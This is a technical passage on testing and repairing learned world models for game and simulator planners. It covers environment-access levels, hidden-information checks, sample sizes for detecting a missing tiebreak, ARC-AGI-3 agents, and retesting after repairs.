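Reinforcement learning researchers distinguish several ways an agent can interact with an environment. Krishnamurthy, Li and Sekhari (2025), in *The Role of Environment Access in Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, start from ordinary play, in which every episode begins at the start. A local simulator also lets the agent return to any state it has already seen and continue from there. A generative model goes further and answers questions about any action in any state. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*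 (2025) adds the case where the agent has only recorded data. From weakest to strongest, these levels allow the following checks:

| Access to the true environment | Checks it allows |
|---|---|
| Recorded games only | Replaying the recordings through the candidate |
| Play from the start | Random games; games by the candidate's own planner, a person or an already trained program |
| Return to a saved state | Games by a reference player that searches the true rules; deepest-first search; enumeration; splitting |
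| Query of any state | Comparison over a grid; positions set up by hand |

Recorded games show the result of only one action in each state. If a recorded Connect Four player chose the centre column, the recording can't show whether the candidate handles the other six columns correctly.

A reference player that searches needs a true game that can be returned to the current position, because before each move it tries hundreds of continuations in that game and goes back after each one. The candidate's own planner searches inside the candidate, so it needs the true environment only for the moves it plays. A strong player that doesn't search, such as a trained neural network, also needs only to play games from the start.

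Returning to a saved state is often easy. *Sample Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning via Local Planning* (2023) points out that most simulators can save their state to a checkpoint, and that a saved state is known to be plausible because the agent has already been there. A tester who can query any state doesn't have that assurance. For example, the tester could query a state inside Aguilar Martín's closed ring, where the solid-disc model would fail, although no vehicle can get in.

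A tester with stronger access still has to decide which states to check. *The Power of Resets in Online Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes choosing which saved states to revisit as perhaps the greatest difficulty in using a local simulator. In the version of Beacon where every move is safe, a candidate could be wrong in only one of 65,536 final positions, so a tester who can query any of them may still need to try nearly all of them.

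### Checking what the players can see

Testers at any of these levels of access may or may not see hidden information. One might have only recorded games, but with every player's cards shown. Another might be able to play as many games as they like without ever seeing the opponent's hand.

In games with hidden information, a candidate can be right about every move but wrong about what the players know. This happened in masked tic-tac-toe, where the centre square is hidden. Aguilar Martín had a language model write the program for this game twice, once with the masking rule in the prompt and once without it. The prompt without the rule still asked for a function that gives each player's observation and a function that lists the full positions consistent with it.

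| Written rules | Correct transitions | Correct observations | Correct sets of possible positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Without the masking rule | 100% | 2% | 18% |

Without the rule, the program let both players see the centre. The transition test could not detect this, whichever games it used, because each transition consists of a full position, a move, the next full position and the reward. Masked and ordinary tic-tac-toe have the same transitions, so even a check of all 16,167 would accept a program that implemented the wrong game. Detecting the error requires a separate check of the observation and inference functions.

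A language model made a similar mistake when it wrote a program for six-round Beacon from rules that didn't explain how a player's moves reveal their type. The program scored 1.000 on transitions and 0.000 on inferring hidden states. Beacon provides weaker evidence than masked tic-tac-toe because this was a single attempt, and the program written from the complete rules failed even the transition test.

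The inference function is harder to check when the tester never sees the hidden state. Lehrach and colleagues call this a closed deck; with an open deck, the recordings show everything afterwards. With a closed deck, they had to drop every unit test that compares one hidden state with the next. In the remaining tests, the program guesses a full history of the game, and that history is run through the program's own rules to check that it reproduces what the player saw and did. The tests also include a few random games to check for crashes.

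The table shows how often the inference function passed on new games, and how many language-model calls it took to write the program.

| Game | Open deck | Closed deck | Calls, open deck | Calls, closed deck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leduc poker | 100% | 97.1% | 4.4 | 9.0 |
| Quadranto | 98.6% | 95.2% | 6.0 | 99.0 |
| Bargaining | 100% | 67.4% | 23.0 | 88.2 |
| Gin rummy | 53.8% | 9.5% | 500 | 500 |

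The closed-deck program for Bargaining passed every test on its five training games but failed a third of the tests on new games. Closed-deck tests are also weaker, because a wrong history can fit what the player saw. For example, a poker program with an extra jack in its deck could reproduce every recorded observation, but a planner using it would calculate the wrong odds.

Lehrach and colleagues found that the closed-deck agents still beat or matched Gemini 2.5 Pro and did not play much worse overall. This is somewhat reassuring about these games, but Gemini often makes illegal moves, so it is unlikely to exploit a subtle error.

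### Three ways to find the missing tiebreak

In army5x5a, a tester could look for the missing tiebreak using random games, a reference player's games, or the win rate of the candidate's planner. The estimates in this subsection are calculated from Aguilar Martín's measured rates, but he did not run these tests.

**Random games.** About 117 random games, which average 32 moves and involve no search, give a 95 percent chance of seeing the tiebreak.

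**Reference games.** In his measurements, 27.5 percent of games between skilled players reached the 100-move cap. The number needed for a 95 percent chance of at least one visit is

ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.275) ≈ 9.3,

or 10 games. The rate comes from only 120 games, and its 95 percent interval runs from about 20 to 36 percent, which gives between 7 and 14 games.

But a game that reaches the cap reveals the error only if the pieces are unequal, as they are in about half of the random games that reach it. If the same were true of skilled games, about 13.75 percent of them would reveal the error, and the test would need 21 games. If skilled players kept their pieces so even that only 3 percent of their games ended on the tiebreak, the test would need 99 games.

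Ten reference games take far more computing than 117 random games. The skilled players ran 300 simulations per move, and their games averaged 52 moves in a separate measurement, so each game takes about 15,600 simulations. Each simulation ends with a random playout, so it takes roughly as much work as one random game. Ten reference games therefore take about as much computing as 156,000 random games.

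This suggests a rule for choosing between the two. Suppose that a random game enters the faulty region with probability r, a reference game enters it with probability p, and a reference game takes c times as much computing. For small p and r, the random test needs about 3/r games and the reference test about 3/p, so the reference test takes less computing only if

p / r > c.

The left side, the reach ratio, is at most about 40 for the tiebreak, while c is around 15,600, so random games are better by a factor of hundreds. In Beacon with eight rounds, one reference game is enough and takes at most 3,600 simulations (18 decisions with up to 200 simulations each), while the random test needs 196,000 games. Reference games are worth their computing time when random play almost never reaches the region, as in Beacon, but it reaches the tiebreak far too often for that.

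**Measuring wins.** A tester can also skip the predictions and let the candidate's planner play matches. In Aguilar Martín's largest experiment, leaving out the tiebreak lowered the win rate from the control's 0.495 to 0.404, a deficit of 0.091. To detect a deficit of that size with 80 percent probability, at the usual 5 percent significance level, each of the two kinds of match needs about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.495 × 0.505 + 0.404 × 0.596) / 0.091² ≈ 465

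games. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5 percent and 80 percent. The formula treats every game as a win or a loss. Draws make the scores vary less, so somewhat fewer games may be enough.

The tester could also drop the control matches, because two identical planners that take turns starting must each score one half on average. Comparing the candidate's score with that known value takes only about 235 games. The control matches are still useful for finding faults in the match program.

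| Check | Games | Simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Random games, 95% chance of seeing the tiebreak | 117 | None |
| Reference games, 95% chance of reaching the cap | 10 | About 156,000 |
| Reference games, if half of those at the cap have unequal pieces | 21 | About 330,000 |
| Matches, 80% chance of detecting the deficit | 930 | About 29 million |

The last row assumes 600 simulations per move, as in his experiment, and 52 moves per game.

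Playing matches is the least efficient way to find this one error, but it measures the combined effect of all the candidate's errors, including those nobody thought to look for. It leaves out errors that don't affect play, such as the wrong drag in the cart model. It doesn't show which rule is wrong, and the result applies only to the planner and opponent in the match.

Small deficits take many games to detect, because halving the deficit roughly quadruples the number needed. The programs that Aguilar Martín's language model wrote from complete rules lost 0.024 on average, and reliably detecting a deficit that small would take about 6,800 games of each kind. In Beacon, by contrast, a single loss shows that something is wrong, because two correct players always draw.

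Aguilar Martín's spending follows the same pattern. All the language-model calls in his study of games cost about $2. Writing the programs for a familiar game and playing them against the language model cost 4 to 14 cents, and a grid of experiments on three games cost about 81 cents. Tree search took most of the processor time, partly because he wrote it in plain Python. By the estimate above, his 4,800 match games took around 150 million simulations.

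### Needing the rules to test the rules

A more basic objection is that a reference player has to search the true rules. Anyone who has rules that a planner can search could let the planner use them directly, without playing any worse because of model errors. Aguilar Martín says that drawing new test games is easy because "the harness owns the reference implementation", but for the same reason he needs the learned model in his experiments only to study how such models fail.

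The objection also applies to the usual acceptance test. No rules engine exists for the invented game that Wendelken described. If a programmer writes one to produce the five recorded games, the planner can use it. If people play the games by hand, the tester has only recordings and can't use a search-based reference player.

A check still makes sense when the true environment can answer some questions but not the enormous number that a planner asks.

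**Slow simulators.** Suppose a simulator takes one second per move and its games are as long as those of army5x5a. Then 117 random games take about an hour. A planner that runs 600 simulations of 32 moves each in the simulator would need more than five hours to choose one move, so a fast learned copy is useful. A reference player using the same search in the simulator would take about 12 days to play a full game on one machine. The candidate's planner searches the fast copy, so its game would take less than a minute of simulator time. A tester would have time for random games and the candidate's own games, and perhaps for a few reference games with a smaller search.

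**Physical experiments.** Nobody can save a physical robot's state and return to it exactly, and each run takes time and may cause damage. The tester can therefore do only a few runs, each from the start. Thirty runs without an error rule out only errors that would appear in more than about 10 percent of such runs, so the choice of runs matters a great deal. Liu and colleagues designed a method for this situation that predicts which action will expose an error.

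**Live play.** A server that runs an online game applies the true rules but doesn't let players copy a position, replay a move or see hidden cards. Each test game may cost money or put ranking points at risk. The planner needs a model, and the tester can check it only against games that someone actually plays.

Some projects have nothing to compare the candidate with. In *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models*, Schwoebel, Semenec and colleagues (2026) have a language model write many small simulated worlds as programs, and use them to produce training examples for other models. They accept a program if it has the right form, runs without errors, and satisfies its invariants, which are conditions its author declared in advance that must hold in every state. A second language model can also compare the program with the written rules.

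These checks improved accuracy over accepting programs unchecked, but passing them doesn't show that a program's rules are correct. When Schwoebel and colleagues used a weak language model with 3 billion parameters, every program passed but none got every branch of the rules right. An army5x5a program without the tiebreak would probably pass too, since scoring a capped game as a draw violates no obvious invariant.

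### Agents that write their own game models

In the ARC-AGI-3 games, an agent has no referee to query when it checks its model. It sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and chooses actions, with no description of the rules or the goal. It can restart a level, but it can't save a position partway through or inspect the game's internal state.

Testing also costs points. In the scoring formula that *Tycho* gives, a completed level contributes

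100 × (h / a)², up to a maximum of 115,

where h is a baseline number of actions from human players and a is the number the agent used. An agent that matches a 20-action baseline scores 100 on the level. If it spends ten more actions testing its model, it scores 44. Restarting the level counts as an action too.

Agents therefore check their models mostly against actions they have already taken. The verifier in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification to Solve ARC-AGI-3?* (2026) replays every recorded attempt from the first level onward. After each action, the model must reproduce the game's status and, if the level continues, every cell of the screen. The verifier runs only when the agent chooses to run it. *Tycho* replays only the latest attempt at each level and lets its model leave blank any cells it can't yet predict.

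*OPINE-World* (Courtis, Li and Sanner, 2026) adds two ways to find errors outside the recordings. When a prediction fails while the agent is following a plan, the agent stops and uses the mismatch to repair the model. This is a version of letting the candidate's own planner choose the test states, and it can't find a rule that the model has no way of representing, because no plan will rely on that rule. The agent therefore also tries actions whose effects it has seldom seen or has seen vary without explanation. Without the component that tracks this uncertainty, the system's score on the 25 public games fell by about 20 points from 78.4.

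The strongest evidence that replay doesn't measure a model's usefulness comes from *Tycho*, which compares several ways of maintaining the model, all with the language model Claude Opus 4.8. The table shows the three that use a model. The accuracy figures cover only predictions made before each action, when the model ran successfully.

| How the agent maintains its model | Correct transitions | Level completions predicted | Game-overs predicted | Score |
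|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent writes it | 13.9% | 21.1% | 0 of 12 | 85.36 |
| The agent asks a separate builder when it wants one | 16.2% | 20.0% | 0 of 6 | 88.49 |
| A builder repairs it automatically after each failed check | 88.1% | 77.7% | 0 of 4 | 83.07 |

Automatic repair made the models much more accurate but did not raise the score. It took 1,192 calls to the builder and cost about $8,000, compared with 147 calls and $5,800 when the agent decided for itself. It is unclear whether automatic repair makes play worse, because each method had only one run and the interval for the 5.4-point difference, found by resampling the games, extends from −6.7 to 16.4.

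The game-over column shows that none of the models predicted any of the 22 game-overs before they happened. Replay can test a rule about losing only after the agent has lost, and then only for the ways it has already lost.

This has not prevented agents from doing well. With the newer language models GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5, Tycho completed all 183 levels of the public games. A mistake in these games usually does little harm, because the agent can stop when a prediction fails, repair its model and restart the level with one action. An agent playing army5x5a against an opponent could not recover this way, because its predictions would match the real game for 100 moves and first fail at the final result.

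## What can be done with an error once it is found

Comparing a model's predictions with the real game is enough to find an error, but repairing the model requires working out which rule produced the real result, and that rule isn't in a list of failed predictions. In army5x5a, Aguilar Martín could reliably detect the missing tiebreak, but no set of examples got a language model to add it, while writing the rule down in words worked immediately.

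### Showing a language model the missing tiebreak

He gave GPT-5.4-mini, and in some runs the larger GPT-5.4, the rules of army5x5a without the tiebreak, together with recorded moves in which the tiebreak decided the game. Some of these examples came from games between skilled players. Others came from letting faulty candidates play and correcting the recordings with the true rules, a procedure called DAgger (dataset aggregation). He also collected 54 real endings and constructed 120 positions that legal play cannot produce. The resulting programs played 30 or 40 games against a planner with the true rules.

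| Examples of the tiebreak | Score on the sample | Program contains the rule | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.000 | No | 0.28 |
| About 2, from skilled games | 0.9996 | No | 0.28 |
| 3 to 11, from candidates' own games | 0.994–0.997 | No | 0.28–0.42 |
| 54 real endings, GPT-5.4-mini | 0.959 | No | 0.35 |
| 54 real endings, GPT-5.4 | 0.959 | No | 0.42 |
| 120 constructed positions, GPT-5.4-mini | 0.916 | No | 0.35 |
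| 120 constructed positions, GPT-5.4 | 0.004 | No | 0.05 |
| 120 examples and the complete written rules | 1.000 | Yes | 0.53 |

The third row leaves out one round in which the program failed completely. The win rates are rough because he ran each condition only once. A rate of 0.28 over 40 games has a 95 percent interval from 0.16 to 0.43. So he also read each program's code to see whether it contained the tiebreak.

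If each sample also held 40 random games of about 32 moves, or 1,280 transitions, a program that got all 54 real endings wrong and everything else right would score 1,280/1,334, or 0.96. If it instead got 120 constructed positions wrong, it would score 0.91. Both figures are close to the measured scores, so these programs probably learned nothing from the examples but got no worse on the other transitions.

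GPT-5.4 did much worse with the constructed positions, and its program got almost every transition wrong. Aguilar Martín attributes this to the language model trying to fit results that can't arise in real play and damaging rules it already had right. Without the tiebreak, a program can match those results only by changing something else, which may spoil ordinary moves too. The examples were not harmful in themselves, since GPT-5.4-mini matched a sample with 120 of them on its first attempt once it had the complete rules. The collapse happened in one run with one model, so it is unclear how often such examples would cause one.

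More games didn't help either. In a larger experiment, each model wrote 20 programs at each of three sample sizes (40, 120 and 200 games), with new games in every round of correction, up to 1,400 per run at the largest size. None of the 120 programs contained the tiebreak.

Aguilar Martín then found a fault in his code that might have explained this. The correction messages cut off each error after 200 characters and left out the right answer. The prompt also showed only the first 30 transitions, which could never include an event at move 100. The games included the tiebreak, but the language model hardly ever received it in readable form.

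He corrected the messages so that they showed, for example, that the true game scored a position 1 and −1 where the program scored it 0 and 0. He then reran one setting of the larger experiment, and all 12 new programs still lacked the rule. Nine scored about 0.999 and were wrong only about the tiebreak. The other three ended between 0.11 and 0.59. The faulty messages are therefore unlikely to explain the larger experiment's results, but the rerun did not repeat the runs in the table.

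### Walls and patches

Examples worked much better in the simulators. Aguilar Martín gave the same two models 40 random runs and a description that left out the cart's wall or the pendulum's stop. When the runs included a collision, the models wrote the exact missing rule in 105 of 111 attempts. In four of the six failures, they added the invented second stop, and in the other two their rule covered only part of the wall. One of those two rules stopped the cart only within 0.15 units of the wall and below a certain speed, because the recorded collisions had happened under those conditions.

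The 111 attempts used 56 distinct samples. For 50 of those samples (89 percent, with a 95 percent interval from 78 to 96 percent), every attempt was exact.

These rules are probably easier to infer because the recordings show them almost directly. Each collision leaves the cart at exactly 8.0 with zero velocity, and those are the two numbers the program needs. A recording of the tiebreak, by contrast, shows who won but not that the number of pieces matters.

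The success did not carry over to two dimensions. In the simulator with sticky patches, a vehicle moves on a plane and freezes when it would land inside a circle. Neither model recovered the region in any of 156 attempts, including some with a square patch and some with more guidance and three times as many correction rounds. In the basic version, half of the 76 programs made everything beyond a straight line sticky instead of the circle.

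Aguilar Martín narrowed down the cause by giving GPT-5.4 part of the rule. When the description gave the circles' centres and left out only the radius, GPT-5.4 found the exact radius in all 20 attempts. When it was told only that the regions were circles, it found them in none of 20 attempts. An ordinary least-squares fit, which takes a few lines of code, recovered the nearer circle to within 0.1 from the same recordings in 12 of 20 samples. When he changed the starting positions so that the vehicle touched the circle from more directions, the fit succeeded on all 20 samples, but GPT-5.4 still failed every time.

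The evidence was therefore sufficient, but the language model did not carry out the calculation. It had no tool for this, and Aguilar Martín notes that he did not try giving it one. This limits what the experiment shows about coding agents, which can write and run a program to do the fitting.

### Newer models and unstated rules

All of these results concern GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini, apart from small checks with two other models. Nobody seems to have published the same repairs with a newer model, but agents playing ARC-AGI-3 face a similar problem because they aren't told the rules.

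With GPT-5.5, the agent in *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* fully solved 15 of the 25 public games. The agent in *Memento 3* (2026) keeps a written rulebook, revises it after observing play, and turns it into a program that it checks against the game. It cleared every level of all 25 games with 44 percent of the actions people needed. The agent has to work out each rule from play before it can code it, and that first step failed in army5x5a.

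Recent general models also do well at this. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent on the benchmark's standard test setup and 99.9 percent with one adapted to OpenAI's models. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, recordings show the model building working models of unfamiliar mechanics and keeping notes on objects, coordinates and rules. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) notes that GPT-6 Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 100 percent with the adapted setup.

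Current models can therefore infer unstated rules from play, and one might well recognise the tiebreak from 54 examples. The scores are not enough to show this, though, because an agent in an ARC-AGI-3 game can act to test a guess and usually sees the result at once. A tiebreak takes effect only at the end of a long game, and most games don't trigger it.

How much evidence a repair needs also depends on the kind of model. In *How Many Exposures Does a World Model Need?*, Onoda, Kawano and colleagues (2026) measured this for a neural network that predicts the next screen of an ARC-AGI-3 game. They trained it on other games, then updated its weights after every move of a new one. They tracked 69 mechanics, such as a tile that rotates whatever lands on it, and counted how many times each had to occur before the network's predictions of its effects stayed at least 80 percent accurate. The network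 reached that level for four in five mechanics, and for half of them within about 80 occurrences. Without updates, it reached that level for only one in seven.

The tiebreak occurs in about one random game in 40, so 80 occurrences would take roughly 3,200 games. The comparison is loose because Onoda and colleagues left out mechanics that typically occurred fewer than three times in a recording, which would exclude a rule that applies once, at the end of a game.

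The updates also caused a new error. After the network learned how an object moves, it predicted that the object would pass through the first wall it met. On these first blocked moves, it correctly predicted no change in 58 percent of the cells that stayed the same, compared with 89 percent for the network without updates.

### Retraining on the states a planner visits

A common remedy for neural models used in robotics is to run the planner's own plans in the true simulator and retrain the model on what happened, as in *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*. The original model in that paper had learned only from expert recordings.

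The researchers measured how often planning reached the goal on three tasks: pushing a T-shaped block, moving through a maze, and getting past a wall. One planner improved its actions by following the model's gradients, and the other used CEM, the sampling method described earlier. Each planner either made a single plan or replanned as it went. The table gives success rates in percent, before and after retraining.

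| Task | Gradient planner, one plan | Gradient planner, replanning | CEM, one plan | CEM, replanning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block | 54 → 52 | 76 → 76 | 78 → 90 | 92 → 92 |
| Maze | 24 → 14 | 68 → 88 | 90 → 62 | 90 → 96 |
| Wall | 10 → 18 | 80 → 80 | 74 → 54 | 82 → 90 |

The 74 percent comes from the original model's developers, and the researchers got only 32 percent when they tried to reproduce it. In this table, retraining never lowered the success rate of planners that replanned, but for single plans it sometimes raised it and sometimes lowered it. On the block task, the retrained model was at least as accurate on the planner's actions as on the expert recordings, yet the gradient planner did no better. Training on recordings slightly altered to make the model's error as large as possible gave larger and more consistent gains.

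Retraining can also correct an error in the wrong way. *World Models Dream of Success* (2026) takes robot models that predict success for actions that fail and retrains them on failures confirmed by execution. It warns that lower optimism alone does not show that a model is repaired. A model that predicted failure for every action would also be less optimistic, but it would be useless for planning. The paper's tests support keeping successful recordings from the same demonstrations in the training data.

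### Fencing off a refuted region

A planner can also avoid a known error without repairing the model. In Aguilar Martín's simulators, the planner compares each prediction with what happens. When they differ, it places a fence at the predicted position and from then on cuts short any imagined run that comes near it.

On the cart and pendulum, one collision was enough for the method to keep the planner away from the obstacle. On the closed ring, Aguilar Martín ran 16 episodes per version and found that the same method had no effect. The side of the ring facing the vehicle is about 16 units long, and each fence covers a radius of 0.5. The planner hit the ring a few times per episode and kept finding gaps between the fences.

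| Defence for the model without a ring | Play cost |
|---|---|
| None | 0.999 |
| Separate fences, radius 0.5 | 1.003 |
| Separate fences, radius 2.0 | 0.742 |
| Fences joined and extended along the ring, erased after each episode | 0.957 |
| The same joined fences, kept between episodes | 0.058 |

In the last version, the vehicle hit the ring twice in its first episode and never again. From the second episode on, it earned as much as a planner with the true rules. The remaining shortfall of 0.058 is an average over 16 episodes, and almost all of it comes from the first, which lost about 94 percent of the possible return.

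Fences don't help when the model predicts an obstacle that isn't there. If the vehicle starts inside the ring, the solid-disc model predicts that every move will fail, so all plans look equally bad and cutting some short changes nothing. Aguilar Martín instead had the planner replace predicted stops with the ordinary equations of motion near any place where the model had predicted a stop but the vehicle moved. This reduced the play cost from 1.769 to 0.029, but it requires knowing those equations.

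All these defences require the planner to make a first mistake that it can tolerate, and in army5x5a that mistake is a lost game. The planner would then have to work out which earlier moves led to the loss.

### New games for a repaired model

When a developer reruns the failed test after a repair, the new program should pass. But the 3/N limit no longer applies, because a program corrected until it passes one sample will pass that sample even if it makes errors elsewhere.

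In one extreme case, the sample for a ring program contained a single contact, and the program froze the vehicle only when the vehicle's state exactly matched the state recorded at that contact. The program scored 1.000 on that sample but failed a new one, and it would have let the vehicle drive through the rest of the ring. Of 214 programs for the ring simulators that passed their own sample, 121 failed an independent one, and every failure occurred at a contact.

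In *Executable JavaScript as a Checkable Specification Language* (2026), language models wrote programs to reproduce 28 short recordings of a real computer system. The models were then shown their failures with the correct results and had one chance to rewrite the programs. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 could use this feedback, but the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 could not. The paper discloses that the rewritten programs were tested on the same 28 recordings, so it presents the result as a measure of how well a model uses precise corrections. The result doesn't show how accurate the programs are on other recordings.

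Drawing new games for every attempt helps, but a developer must also count the attempts, because each one adds a chance of a false pass. In the larger army5x5a experiment, a batch of 120 games missed the tiebreak 4.6 percent of the time. Each run could draw up to seven batches and stopped at the first clean one, which raised the chance of a false pass to about 28 percent. Six of 20 runs with GPT-5.4-mini and three of 20 with GPT-5.4 passed this way without the tiebreak rule.

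The new games should also include the situation the repair was meant to fix. Suppose a repaired army5x5a program now scores nine tiebreak endings in ten correctly. About one random game in 400 exposes the remaining mistake, so a 95 percent chance of finding it takes about 1,180 new random games. A tester who can set up positions near move 100 with unequal pieces needs only 29 new endings for the same chance. These should differ from the endings used for the repair, which the program might have memorised. Random games are still necessary, since the repair may have broken something else.
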